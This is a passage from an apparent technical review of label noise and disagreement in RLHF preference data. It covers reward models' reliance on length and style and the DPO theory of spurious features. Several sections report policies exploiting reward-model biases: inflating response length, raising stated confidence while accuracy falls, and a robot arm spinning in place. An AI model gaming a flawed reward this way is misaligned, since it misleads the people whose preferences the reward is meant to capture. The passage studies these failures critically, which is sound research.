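$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Training minimises the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice:

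$$\log\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}\right).$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of an image classifier, with two responses in place of two classes. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same number to both changes nothing. The table shows what the model predicts for different gaps. The last column assumes that two people choose independently.

| Score gap | People who prefer the higher-scoring response | Pairs of people who make the same choice |
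|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

Under this model, disagreement is expected, and its amount shows how close two responses are. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer response A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. Deleting the other 27 labels as errors would make the vote unanimous, and the loss would then keep falling as the gap grew without limit.

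Real errors distort the gaps between responses' scores. Suppose annotators click on the wrong response 10% of the time. A true gap of 2 looks like 1.4, and a true gap of 4 looks like 2.0. The better response still wins most of the votes, just as random flips leave the most likely class unchanged, but the gaps are no longer consistent with each other. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, adding the two noisy gaps puts A ahead of C by 2.8. When annotators compare A and C directly, the gap is 2.0. No set of scores fits all three comparisons, however many labels there are.

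### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from chance slips, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a scale of 0 to 100. They attributed only 9% of these cases to confusion about the task and 57% to the annotator having no real opinion. One annotator scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The annotators were rating single responses, but an annotator with no opinion who had to choose between two responses would also produce random labels.

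Annotators also disagree because the two responses are nearly equal. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

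Annotators also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read samples of disputed pairs from two data sets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to find the causes. Differences in response length played a part in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and vague prompts played a part in 20% and 22%. They conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve such matters of taste or interpretation.

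That figure probably overstates the role of taste. Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a reason can find one even when the annotator slipped. The list of causes has no category for annotator slips. Its "errors" category (14% and 24%) covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators notice and others miss.

Finally, annotators can share a bias towards something that does not make a response better. Length is the usual example. Zhang and colleagues note earlier evidence that annotators favour longer responses overall, even though individuals disagree about how much detail they want. Length is then a spurious feature, and rewarding it is like labelling a bird by its background.

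### Which of these average out?

Collecting more labels helps when annotators make random mistakes, because those mistakes favour neither response. The better response's lead in votes becomes easier to detect, although the mistakes still make the gap between the two responses' scores too small. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, the votes approach an even split, which correctly gives a score gap near zero.

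Collecting more data does not remove differences between people. With more labels, the split in votes approaches the share of annotators who hold each view, so the result depends on who the annotators are. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes how standard training pools everyone's judgments and fits a single score. A response that half of the annotators love and half dislike can get the same score as one that leaves everybody indifferent.

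Biases that annotators share do not average out either. Suppose annotators act as if the longer response had an extra half point in its score. Between two equally good responses, 62% of them choose the longer one. With 100 labels, the chance error in that percentage is about 5 percentage points, so the 12-point excess could be mostly luck. With 10,000 labels, the chance error is half a percentage point, so the excess is clear and the reward model learns the bias more reliably.

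Ghafouri and colleagues found signs that inconsistent annotators' ratings differ from others' in a shared direction, not just at random. In PluriHarms, a data set of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, since anyone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 is automatically consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

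### How often do annotators agree?

Published agreement rates for preference data range from poor to nearly perfect, and much of the difference comes from filtering. The table gives a weighted kappa, which penalises reversing a strong preference much more than a small difference in strength.

| Data set | Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | After filtering | 0.890 |
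| HelpSteer2-Preference | After filtering | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer2 | All | 0.389 |
| MultiPref | All | 0.268 |

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five labels for each pair of responses, on a scale from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". They kept the three labels that agreed best and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points. Selecting labels this way raises the measured agreement. If there were only two options, any five labels would include three identical ones, even if the annotators chose at random. The effect is weaker on the HelpSteer scale, which has six levels of preference, but it remains. The kappa of 0.890 therefore measures agreement among the published labels rather than among all the labels collected. The HelpSteer2 figure for all labels also comes from a different task,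 in which annotators rated each response separately and Zhang and colleagues compared the ratings.

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, but these shares depend on the number of annotators. With four annotators per pair, as in MultiPref, 34% of pairs would have at least one dissenter if each annotator reversed the correct answer 10% of the time. Agreement (kappa) would then be about 0.64, far above the measured 0.268, so MultiPref must contain much more disagreement than errors at that rate would produce.

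Percent agreement also depends on how researchers count ties. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports that two annotators comparing dialogues agreed 47.4% of the time with ties included and 65.1% without. *MindTailor* (2026) cites corresponding figures of about 63% and 81% from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. Part of the increase occurs because annotators are more likely to agree by chance with two options than with three. In the dialogue study, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose from 0.189 to 0.304, so ties accounted for some of the real disagreement too.

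An agreement rate cannot be converted into a noise rate without further assumptions. If every pair had a clear winner and annotators made random mistakes, 65.1% agreement would imply that 23% of the labels were wrong. But annotators who made no mistakes would agree just as often if every pair had a score gap of 1.2 under the Bradley–Terry model. Removing errors makes sense under the first explanation, but under the second every label should be kept.

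Asking the same person to repeat a comparison shows how much labels vary even without differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for responses they had first called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better. People would be expected to be less consistent when two responses are close, but the sample is small enough that the difference could be chance.

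Such checks are impossible with most public data. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public preference data sets either have one annotator per example or combine the votes into a single label.

### Why a flagged label need not be wrong

When an example has only one label, researchers can still compare it with a model's prediction. Cleanlab, a widely used software library, flags labels that are unlikely according to a model trained on the rest of the data. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to five data sets in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*.

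| Data set | Annotators | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues call these estimated noise ratios, but say only that the flagged samples "potentially" contain noise. A flag means that the model disagrees with the label, and the model may be wrong. The label may also record a close call or a minority preference.

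The high figures for HH-RLHF and SHP may have another cause. The method that Pan and colleagues study scores responses one at a time, but the labels in these two data sets come from comparing pairs of responses. The preferred response from a bad pair can be worse than the rejected response from a good pair. If Cleanlab judged each response separately, it would tend to flag both labels even though both comparisons were correct.

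If 47.8% of the labels in SHP were random flips, even a perfect model could predict only 52.2% of new recorded labels. A reward model that clearly beats 52.2% on held-out SHP comparisons would show that fewer than 47.8% of the labels are random flips.

A low share of flagged labels can also be misleading. If annotators consistently favour long responses, a model trained on their labels learns to predict that preference, so the biased labels match its predictions and aren't flagged. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 favours its own responses and scores 86.0% on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments, yet Cleanlab flagged only 6.1% of UltraFeedback. The two percentages come from different data, but a consistent annotator can clearly make more mistakes than Cleanlab finds.

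### Errors that depend on what is being compared

Researchers can measure the effect of label errors directly by creating the errors themselves. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) does this with simulated robots. An artificial teacher compares two short clips of a robot's movement. It has access to the true reward, so the researchers introduce every error deliberately. A reward model learns from the teacher's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the robot's controller then learns by trial and error to earn a high predicted reward.

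Li and colleagues compared uniform noise with several kinds of *feature-dependent noise*, their name for errors that depend on the input:

- **Similarity noise** is more common when the clips are alike. The researchers measured likeness either from the raw movements or from a compressed version produced by a neural network.
- **Magnitude noise** depends on the difference between the clips in some physical quantity, such as the force on the robot's joints.
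- **Margin noise** affects the pairs that the current reward model finds hardest to separate.
- **Hybrid noise** combines margin noise with one of the other two.

The reward models were trained with RIME, a method that filters and corrects suspicious labels. The table shows the final true reward the robots earned when 30% of labels were wrong, averaged over five runs. Higher is better.

| Noise | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
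|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similarity (raw movements) | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similarity (compressed) | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Magnitude | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Hybrid: raw similarity and margin | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Hybrid: magnitude and margin | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Feature-dependent noise lowered reward more than uniform noise did on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but usually less on Walker. Across these three tasks and noise rates from 10% to 40%, it led to a lower reward than uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons, and on three robot-arm tasks it did so in 47 of 60. These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because results varied a lot between runs and comparisons at the same task and noise rate share one uniform-noise baseline. Li and colleagues also chose the mixture of magnitude and margin noise separately for each task and noise rate,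 which may exaggerate the mixture's effect.

RIME's method suggests why structured errors are harder to detect. It treats a label as reliable if the reward model's prediction is close to it. As with mislabelled images, a wrong label has a noticeably high loss if the model is confident about the pair. But if the model gives one clip only a 55% chance of being better, a correct label has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.80, which are hard to tell apart. Margin noise affects only these close pairs, whereas uniform flips also affect clear ones. Margin noise also changes as the reward model learns, because the teacher always mislabels whichever pairs are currently closest.

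Li and colleagues did not measure how many wrong labels RIME found. They call noise harder to detect when the robot earns less reward, but the reward also depends on how much harm each undetected error does. Errors about nearly identical clips can be hard to detect and fairly harmless. In a pole-balancing task, a small AI model that judged images was wrong 45.8% of the time. The controller still scored −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform noise at the same rate, because most of the model's errors involved similar images. A larger model was wrong 7% of the time, and the controller scored worse with its labels than under uniform noise (−158 versus −22), though that result comes from a single run.

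The study also compared RIME with three methods that do not filter labels. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the tests on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering generalises poorly. But if all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first in 75% of tests, so RIME did better than chance on Walker and Quadruped.

When annotators share a taste for length, their errors all favour the longer response, whereas most of these noise models don't produce errors that consistently favour one feature. The artificial teacher's errors depend on the clips' features, but not on whether those features favour the better clip or the worse one.

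The closest test of a shared bias uses an adversarial teacher, which flips labels where the reward model already favours the wrong answer. At 30% noise, this cut the reward from 313 to 85 on Quadruped and from 473 to 408 on HalfCheetah, but the reward on Walker was 550, higher than under uniform noise. A filter that compares labels with predictions is poorly suited to catching such errors because the predictions agree with the wrong labels.

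## What do reward models learn from noisy preferences?

The most direct way to test what reward models learn from noisy preferences is to flip a known share of the preference labels, train reward models on the result, and measure how strongly their scores depend on length or style. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) did this for length. Most other tests with flipped labels measured only accuracy, and much of the evidence that reward models use shortcuts comes from data without added noise.

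### Flipped labels and length

Wu used HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, and randomly reversed which answer was marked as preferred in up to half of its 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained reward models from two language models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, for one pass through the data. Wu then used the reward models to score 17,104 unseen responses and correlated the scores with response length.

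| Pairs reversed | Correlation between score and length | Fall in accuracy, smaller model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | – |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 17.4 |

As the share of reversed labels rose to 30%, the correlation between scores and length grew while accuracy barely changed. We would expect this if noise hides subtle features before conspicuous ones. But the effect is small. Length accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores with the original labels and about 8% with 30% of them reversed.

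Wu puts the increase higher, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. But these figures aren't directly comparable, because 0.16 is an ordinary correlation and 0.39 is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores. When half the pairs are reversed, the labels contain no information about the responses, so any remaining link between score and length must come from something else, such as the language model's pretraining.

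A bigger problem is that the correlation pools responses to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, so it does not control how scores vary across prompts. Noise shrinks these within-prompt differences, so the pooled correlation could rise even if length had no greater effect within any pair.

Pooled correlations have misled researchers before. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published correction for length bias on five reward models. The correction cut the average size of the pooled correlation between response length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Within single prompts, however, four of the models now gave longer responses lower scores, and in three of them this link was stronger than the original one.

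Accuracy is an even poorer guide to which features a model uses. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four preference data sets and trained four language models on each. Accuracy changed little until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, though a model that peaks at 70% accuracy would keep 71% of its peak by guessing. The predicted probabilities moved towards one half, as expected when labels are flipped at random.

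Wu found the same shrinkage in the scores. Reversing 16% of the pairs halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected responses, while the larger model's gap halved at 33%. Random flips shrink this gap even for the best possible predictor, so a smaller gap isn't evidence that a model has switched to different features.

Reversed labels may do more harm on close pairs than on clear ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model's choices differed from the original model's on 40% of test pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps, they differed on only 23%. This is surprising, because a reversed label on a clear pair contradicts more of what the other labels teach. Wu points out that people's stated preferences are also least stable on close pairs.

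### Easy and hard pairs

RM-Bench, a test of reward models, measures reliance on style more specifically. In its easy pairs the better response is longer or more heavily formatted, and in its hard pairs the worse response is. A model that ignored style would do equally well on both, while one that followed only style would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong.

If $e$ and $h$ are the accuracies on equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, the model's choices agree with quality and with style at rates of

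$$\text{quality: } \frac{e+h}{2}, \qquad \text{style: } \frac{1+(e-h)}{2}.$$

The gap $e-h$ therefore widens as the model's choices agree with style more often. If the gap shrinks, the model may have learned to disregard style or may be closer to guessing, and its agreement with quality distinguishes the two cases.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, where labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. This is milder than flipping labels, because only three of the seven levels favor the wrong response. The table shows their RM-Bench results and the two agreement rates calculated from them.

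| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | Easy | Hard | Gap | Agrees with quality | Agrees with style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 86.2% | 41.8% | 44.4 | 64.0% | 72.2% |
| 25% | 11% | 85.7% | 43.0% | 42.7 | 64.4% | 71.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 88.6% | 34.6% | 54.0 | 61.6% | 77.0% |
| 75% | 32% | 76.8% | 40.5% | 36.3 | 58.7% | 68.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 54.2% | 37.1% | 17.1 | 45.7% | 58.6% |

With 50% of the labels replaced, the model followed style more and quality less, as one would expect if noise pushed it towards a shortcut. Beyond that the gap shrank, but agreement with quality kept falling, so the model had not learned to ignore style. With every label replaced, its choices still agreed with style 58.6% of the time. As in Wu's experiment, the model preferred a surface feature even when that preference could not have come from the labels.

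The wider gap at 50% replacement may well be due to chance. Afsharrad and colleagues also report a second model trained with the same method on the same data without added noise. Its accuracies were 79.8% and 48.7%, a gap of 31.1 points. The gaps for the two noise-free models differ by 13 points, more than the 10-point increase at 50% replacement, though longer training may explain part of that difference.

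Another of their tests, which serves as a control, moved labels up or down by one level. This can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses one. As the share of shifted labels rose from 25% to 100%, the gap was 42.6, 45.6, 44.7 and 51.5 points. If these shifts can change the gap by about seven points without reversing any preference, a single result at each noise level cannot establish a trend.

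### Did noise disrupt shortcuts?

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) report in *PaTaRM* that moderate noise can help. They compared *scalar* reward models, which output a number directly, with their own *generative* model, PaTaRM, which writes evaluation criteria and a judgment before it gives a score. They trained PaTaRM with reinforcement learning, rewarding judgments that put the preferred response above the rejected one.

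With 10–20% of the labels flipped, the scalar model's best accuracy on RewardBench fell, while PaTaRM's rose above its level without added noise. Jian and colleagues think the flips disrupted superficial patterns and forced PaTaRM to reason more deeply, but they measured only accuracy on RewardBench in this test, not any such pattern. The gap between easy and hard pairs on RM-Bench would have been a natural check, since they already had RM-Bench results for models trained without added noise.

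The explanation also conflicts with the theory of random label flips. According to that theory, random flips do not specifically affect superficial features and should, if anything, obscure subtle features first.

A simpler explanation is that noise slowed training. Jian and colleagues report step-by-step accuracy for a third model, an ordinary generative one that takes both responses as input and outputs which is better. After 64 steps, its accuracy was 86.2% with the original labels and 84.0% with 20% of them flipped. Its peaks were 87.16% and 87.23%, a difference far smaller than the standard error of about 0.6 points on RewardBench's 3,000 pairs. By the last step, the run with the original labels had passed its peak, while the run with flipped labels was still improving. Comparing peaks can therefore favour noisy labels even if they only delay overfitting.

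With half of the labels flipped, the scalar model and the ordinary generative model both fell to chance performance, while PaTaRM's performance dropped and then partly recovered. Those labels carry no information about which response is better, so the recovery must have come from abilities the model already had. Jian and colleagues suggest that averaging over several written judgments preserved what the model had learned in an earlier stage of training.

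*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) makes the related claim that label smoothing, by keeping the loss from approaching zero, leads the reward model to learn robust features and perform better. The better performance is consistent with this explanation but does not show which features the model learned.

### Shortcuts without added noise

The evidence that reward models use shortcuts at all is much stronger. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three data sets: human judgments of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). For each prompt, they measured the correlation between score and length across eight responses, which avoids the problem with pooling responses to different prompts.

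| Data set | Pairs in which the longer response won | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Length predicted the labels less well in WebGPT than in the other datasets, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores followed length most closely. Length accounted for about half of the variation in those scores. A weak feature can dominate a reward model that learns little else from the labels, and the WebGPT model was only six percentage points more accurate than the rule "longer is better".

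Singhal and colleagues then tracked the score gap on each training pair over several passes through the data, and for most pairs it stayed near zero. The pairs with large gaps were mostly those where the longer response was preferred, and when the model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer response higher. This looks like what noise should produce if length is conspicuous enough to be above the detection threshold and subtler features are below it, but the researchers didn't vary the noise, and the subtler features may have been hard to learn for other reasons.

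Reward models can learn some features other than length. When Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, the Stack model's correlation with length vanished and its accuracy was still 61.9%. The WebGPT model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, close to guessing, and the RLCD model still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. Adding pairs in which a response to the right prompt beats a response to a different prompt worked better, reducing the correlations with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy.

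*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests reliance more cleanly, using pairs in which the researchers exaggerated one surface feature of a response and kept its other properties, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. On average, such features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices. Running the same test on models trained at several noise rates would answer this section's question far better than a pooled correlation with length.

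Jian and colleagues' RM-Bench results suggest that training on preferences can increase reliance on style. The table shows accuracy for models based on Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to rate responses | 79.5% | 62.8% | 16.7 |
| Scalar reward model | 84.6% | 56.2% | 28.4 |
| PaTaRM after supervised training | 79.6% | 52.7% | 26.9 |
| PaTaRM after reinforcement learning | 82.8% | 74.7% | 8.1 |

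Scalar training raised accuracy where style helps and lowered it where style misleads. The larger Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, with the gap between the two accuracies growing from 16.1 to 29.6 points. The comparison is confounded because the prompted model writes an assessment and the scalar model does not. But the scalar output cannot fully explain the gap, because PaTaRM had one almost as wide after its first stage of training, when it was already writing judgments.

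Reward models also learn shortcuts in simulated robot tasks, where researchers know the true reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on more than 52,000 comparisons of a robot feeding a patient. The model predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, but it had learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, because nearly all the movements in the data approached the mouth from the front. This measure ranks a spoon behind the patient's head above one in the mouth.

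A robot trained on the learned reward succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward. In another task, a robot arm that was supposed to reach for a target learned to spin in place and succeeded 10% of the time, although the reward model was 96.6% accurate. Tien and colleagues also varied the noise in the preferences and found that noise can make such failures worse.

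### What optimisation does to a small bias

A reward model's errors matter most when developers train a language model, called the *policy*, to produce responses that score highly. A penalty of strength $\beta$ usually keeps the policy close to its starting version. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting version gives to response $y$, and $R(y)$ is the response's score, the best policy under this penalty gives it a probability proportional to

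$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a reward model has learned the half-point bias towards length that annotators had in the earlier example. If two equally good responses were equally likely before optimisation and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimised policy produces the longer one $e^5 \approx 148$ times as often as the shorter one.

At a noise rate of 30%, random label noise shrinks the extra half point to 0.2, and the ratio falls to about 7 to 1. This gives little protection, because noise shrinks the reward for quality too. Some training recipes also rescale the scores to a fixed spread, which reverses the shrinkage.

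When Singhal and colleagues optimised a policy on WebGPT, its average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). Only 2% of the gain in reward came from better scores among responses of similar length, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also trained policies on a reward computed from length alone. Language models acting as judges preferred these policies' responses to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models. These judges may share the bias towards length.

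Wu tested a simpler form of optimisation, in which a reward model picks the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. Reward models trained on the original labels improved on a random pick by 0.335 points. With half the labels reversed, the improvement fell to about zero, even though the reward model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. The scoring model was trained on the same data set, so this test would not detect any bias towards length that it shared with the other models.

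### Removing one bias can expose another

To counter the reward for length, Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong public reward model. At the highest penalty, the average response was 170 tokens long instead of 204, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. They call this effect *reward bias substitution*, meaning that the pressure to exploit the reward moves from one feature to another.

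The formula for the best policy shows how this can happen even if the reward model's use of the second feature does not change. Let the score be $g_1$ times a response's length plus $g_2$ times its expressed confidence. If both features are normally distributed in the starting policy, with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, optimisation raises average confidence by

$$\frac{g_2 + \rho\, g_1}{\beta}.$$

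Hedging adds words, so longer responses tend to sound less confident and $\rho$ is negative. With $g_1 = 1$, $g_2 = 0.5$, $\rho = -0.4$ and $\beta = 1$, confidence rises by only 0.1 because the reward for length, $g_1$, reduces the increase. If a correction sets $g_1$ to zero, confidence rises by 0.5 instead.

The experiment does not prove that this happened. The penalty was fixed rather than matched to the reward model's bias, so it may have punished length instead of only removing the reward for it. Shorter answers also leave less room to work through a question, which could lower accuracy even if confidence had no effect.

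Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response is known. The outcome depends on the starting policy, which determines the features that vary together. The easy–hard gap and correlations with length have the same limitation. They measure what a reward model relies on for a given set of responses, but a policy trained against that model may produce very different responses. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included enough evidence to rule out substitution.

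Label noise could make the problem worse. If noise has kept the reward model from learning the subtle signs of quality, correcting for length leaves the policy with mostly other surface features to exploit. This is an inference, since the experiment added no label noise.

### How reward models differ from image classifiers

Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, much as most Waterbirds networks start from ImageNet pretraining. They therefore have many relevant features before preference training begins, and label noise may mainly change how much weight those features get. Pretraining can also introduce unwanted biases, which may be why models trained on uninformative labels still favoured responses for their length or style.

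Reward models are often trained only briefly. Wu's models saw each label once, so they had little opportunity to memorise wrong ones. The arguments of Qiao and Low, in which how much a network relies on a feature depends on how many exceptions it must memorise, should matter less here, though they may still apply to small data sets and longer training. After five passes through data without added noise, the HelpSteer2 model of Afsharrad and colleagues predicted the exact preference level for 60% of its training pairs but only 30% of test pairs. With randomly replaced labels, it fitted its training set less well, so it had not memorised most of the errors.

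Training on pairs removes some shortcuts. Whatever two responses share, such as the topic of the prompt, cancels out of the score difference, so a spurious feature must differ between them. A scalar reward model also does not receive the order of the responses as input. If annotators tend to pick the response on the left and the order is random, their habit becomes random noise. In an image classifier, a habit of choosing one class more often would shift the decision threshold.

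The most important difference may be in the errors that people share. Experimenters who flip labels in Waterbirds know the clean label of every image, but preference data contain errors and disagreements before anyone flips a label. Wu notes that researchers agreed with the HH-RLHF annotators on only about 63% of pairs. If a fifth of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would make 38% wrong.

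The label flips that experimenters add also differ from a shared preference for long answers, which makes labels correlate more strongly with length. An experimenter would imitate that preference by flipping labels only where the shorter response had won. Wu, Shen and colleagues, and Jian and colleagues chose pairs at random or by score gap, and Afsharrad and colleagues changed labels without regard to length.

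## Can randomly labelled ties weaken spurious features in preference training?

Randomly flipping preference labels weakens the evidence for both relevant and spurious features. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose adding random labels only to *ties*, pairs of responses of equal quality. This should weaken spurious features without weakening relevant ones. They also argue that ordinary preference training almost always learns spurious features, even with unlimited data. That argument has a gap, which affects when ties are useful.

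### Two channels for spurious weight

Their theory concerns *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It inverts the previous section's formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$, so that any policy $\pi$ implies a reward relative to the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$R(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

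The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. DPO puts the implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly.

Moya and colleagues describe each response by a list of features and assume that the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of them, up to a constant. Let $d$ be the feature difference between the chosen and the rejected response, and $w$ the change in the weights since the start of training. The loss on a pair is then

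$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\, w\cdot d}\right),$$

which is logistic regression on feature differences. With $\beta = 1$ and starting weights of zero, it is also the loss of a linear reward model, so the results cover both methods.

While $\beta\, w\cdot d$ stays well below 1 in size, a straight line approximates the logistic curve closely. Training then settles where

$$\Sigma w = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu,$$

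with $\mu$ the average of $d$ and $\Sigma$ the table of average products of its entries. Take one relevant feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, whose differences each have a mean square of 1 and an average product of $\rho$. The spurious weight is

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - \rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The term $\mu_s$ is *mean spurious bias*, which arises because chosen responses have more of the spurious feature than rejected ones. The term $\rho\,\mu_c$ is *correlation leakage*, which arises because the spurious feature varies with the relevant one. Moya and colleagues prove that if either $\mu_s$ or $\rho$ differs from zero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero.

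### When the two channels cancel

"Generically" here means for all values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ outside a set of measure zero. But $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ can't vary independently, because the labels link them, and ideal labels put them inside that set, where the result isn't guaranteed to hold.

Suppose that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model on the relevant features alone, with true weights $\theta$ whose spurious entry is zero. Swapping the winner and the loser reverses the sign of $d$ but leaves the product of any two of its entries unchanged, so the labels affect $\mu$ and not $\Sigma$. For small differences in quality, averaging over the annotators' choices gives

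$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Sigma\theta.$$

Substituting this into the previous equation gives $w = \theta/\beta$, and the spurious weight is zero.

For example, let $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, with true weights of 0.4 on the relevant feature and 0 on the spurious one. Then $\mu_c = 0.2$ and $\mu_s = 0.16$, so chosen responses have more of the spurious feature, and both conditions of the theorem hold. Mean bias contributes $2 \times 0.16/0.36 = 0.89$ to the spurious weight, and leakage contributes $-0.89$. The relevant feature gets its correct weight of 0.4.

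The cancellation also holds without the straight-line approximation. The full logistic loss is lowest when the model reproduces the true preference probabilities, which a model with no spurious weight can do. If the features are normally distributed, the spurious weight is zero for any annotators who look only at the relevant features, whether or not they follow Bradley–Terry. Random flips preserve this result because they multiply $\mu$ by $1-2\eta$ and leave $\Sigma$ unchanged, so all weights shrink by the same factor and a weight of zero stays at zero.

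Moya and colleagues assume that human preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change. Their theorem shows that anything that disturbs the balance between $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ will produce some weight on spurious features. Because of this assumption, it cannot show that preference training must learn spurious features under ideal conditions.

### What breaks the cancellation

Many things can interfere with the effect of randomly labelled ties on spurious features, and the paper's appendix on data generation includes several. In one linear simulation, the artificial annotators' scores depend on the spurious features as well as the relevant ones. The model therefore learns to use both, just as a reward model learns to favour long answers when people do.

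In the experiment with a small neural network, preferences depend on a hidden quality, and every feature is a noisy measurement of it. A spurious feature therefore adds information that the relevant features lack, and the best predictor uses it. If one relevant and one spurious feature measure quality with independent errors of variance 1 and 0.5, the best predictor gives the spurious feature twice the weight of the relevant one. The network's data favour the spurious feature much more strongly, because they contain a shortcut equal to six times the quality plus noise of size 0.15, whereas the noise in the relevant features has size 1.

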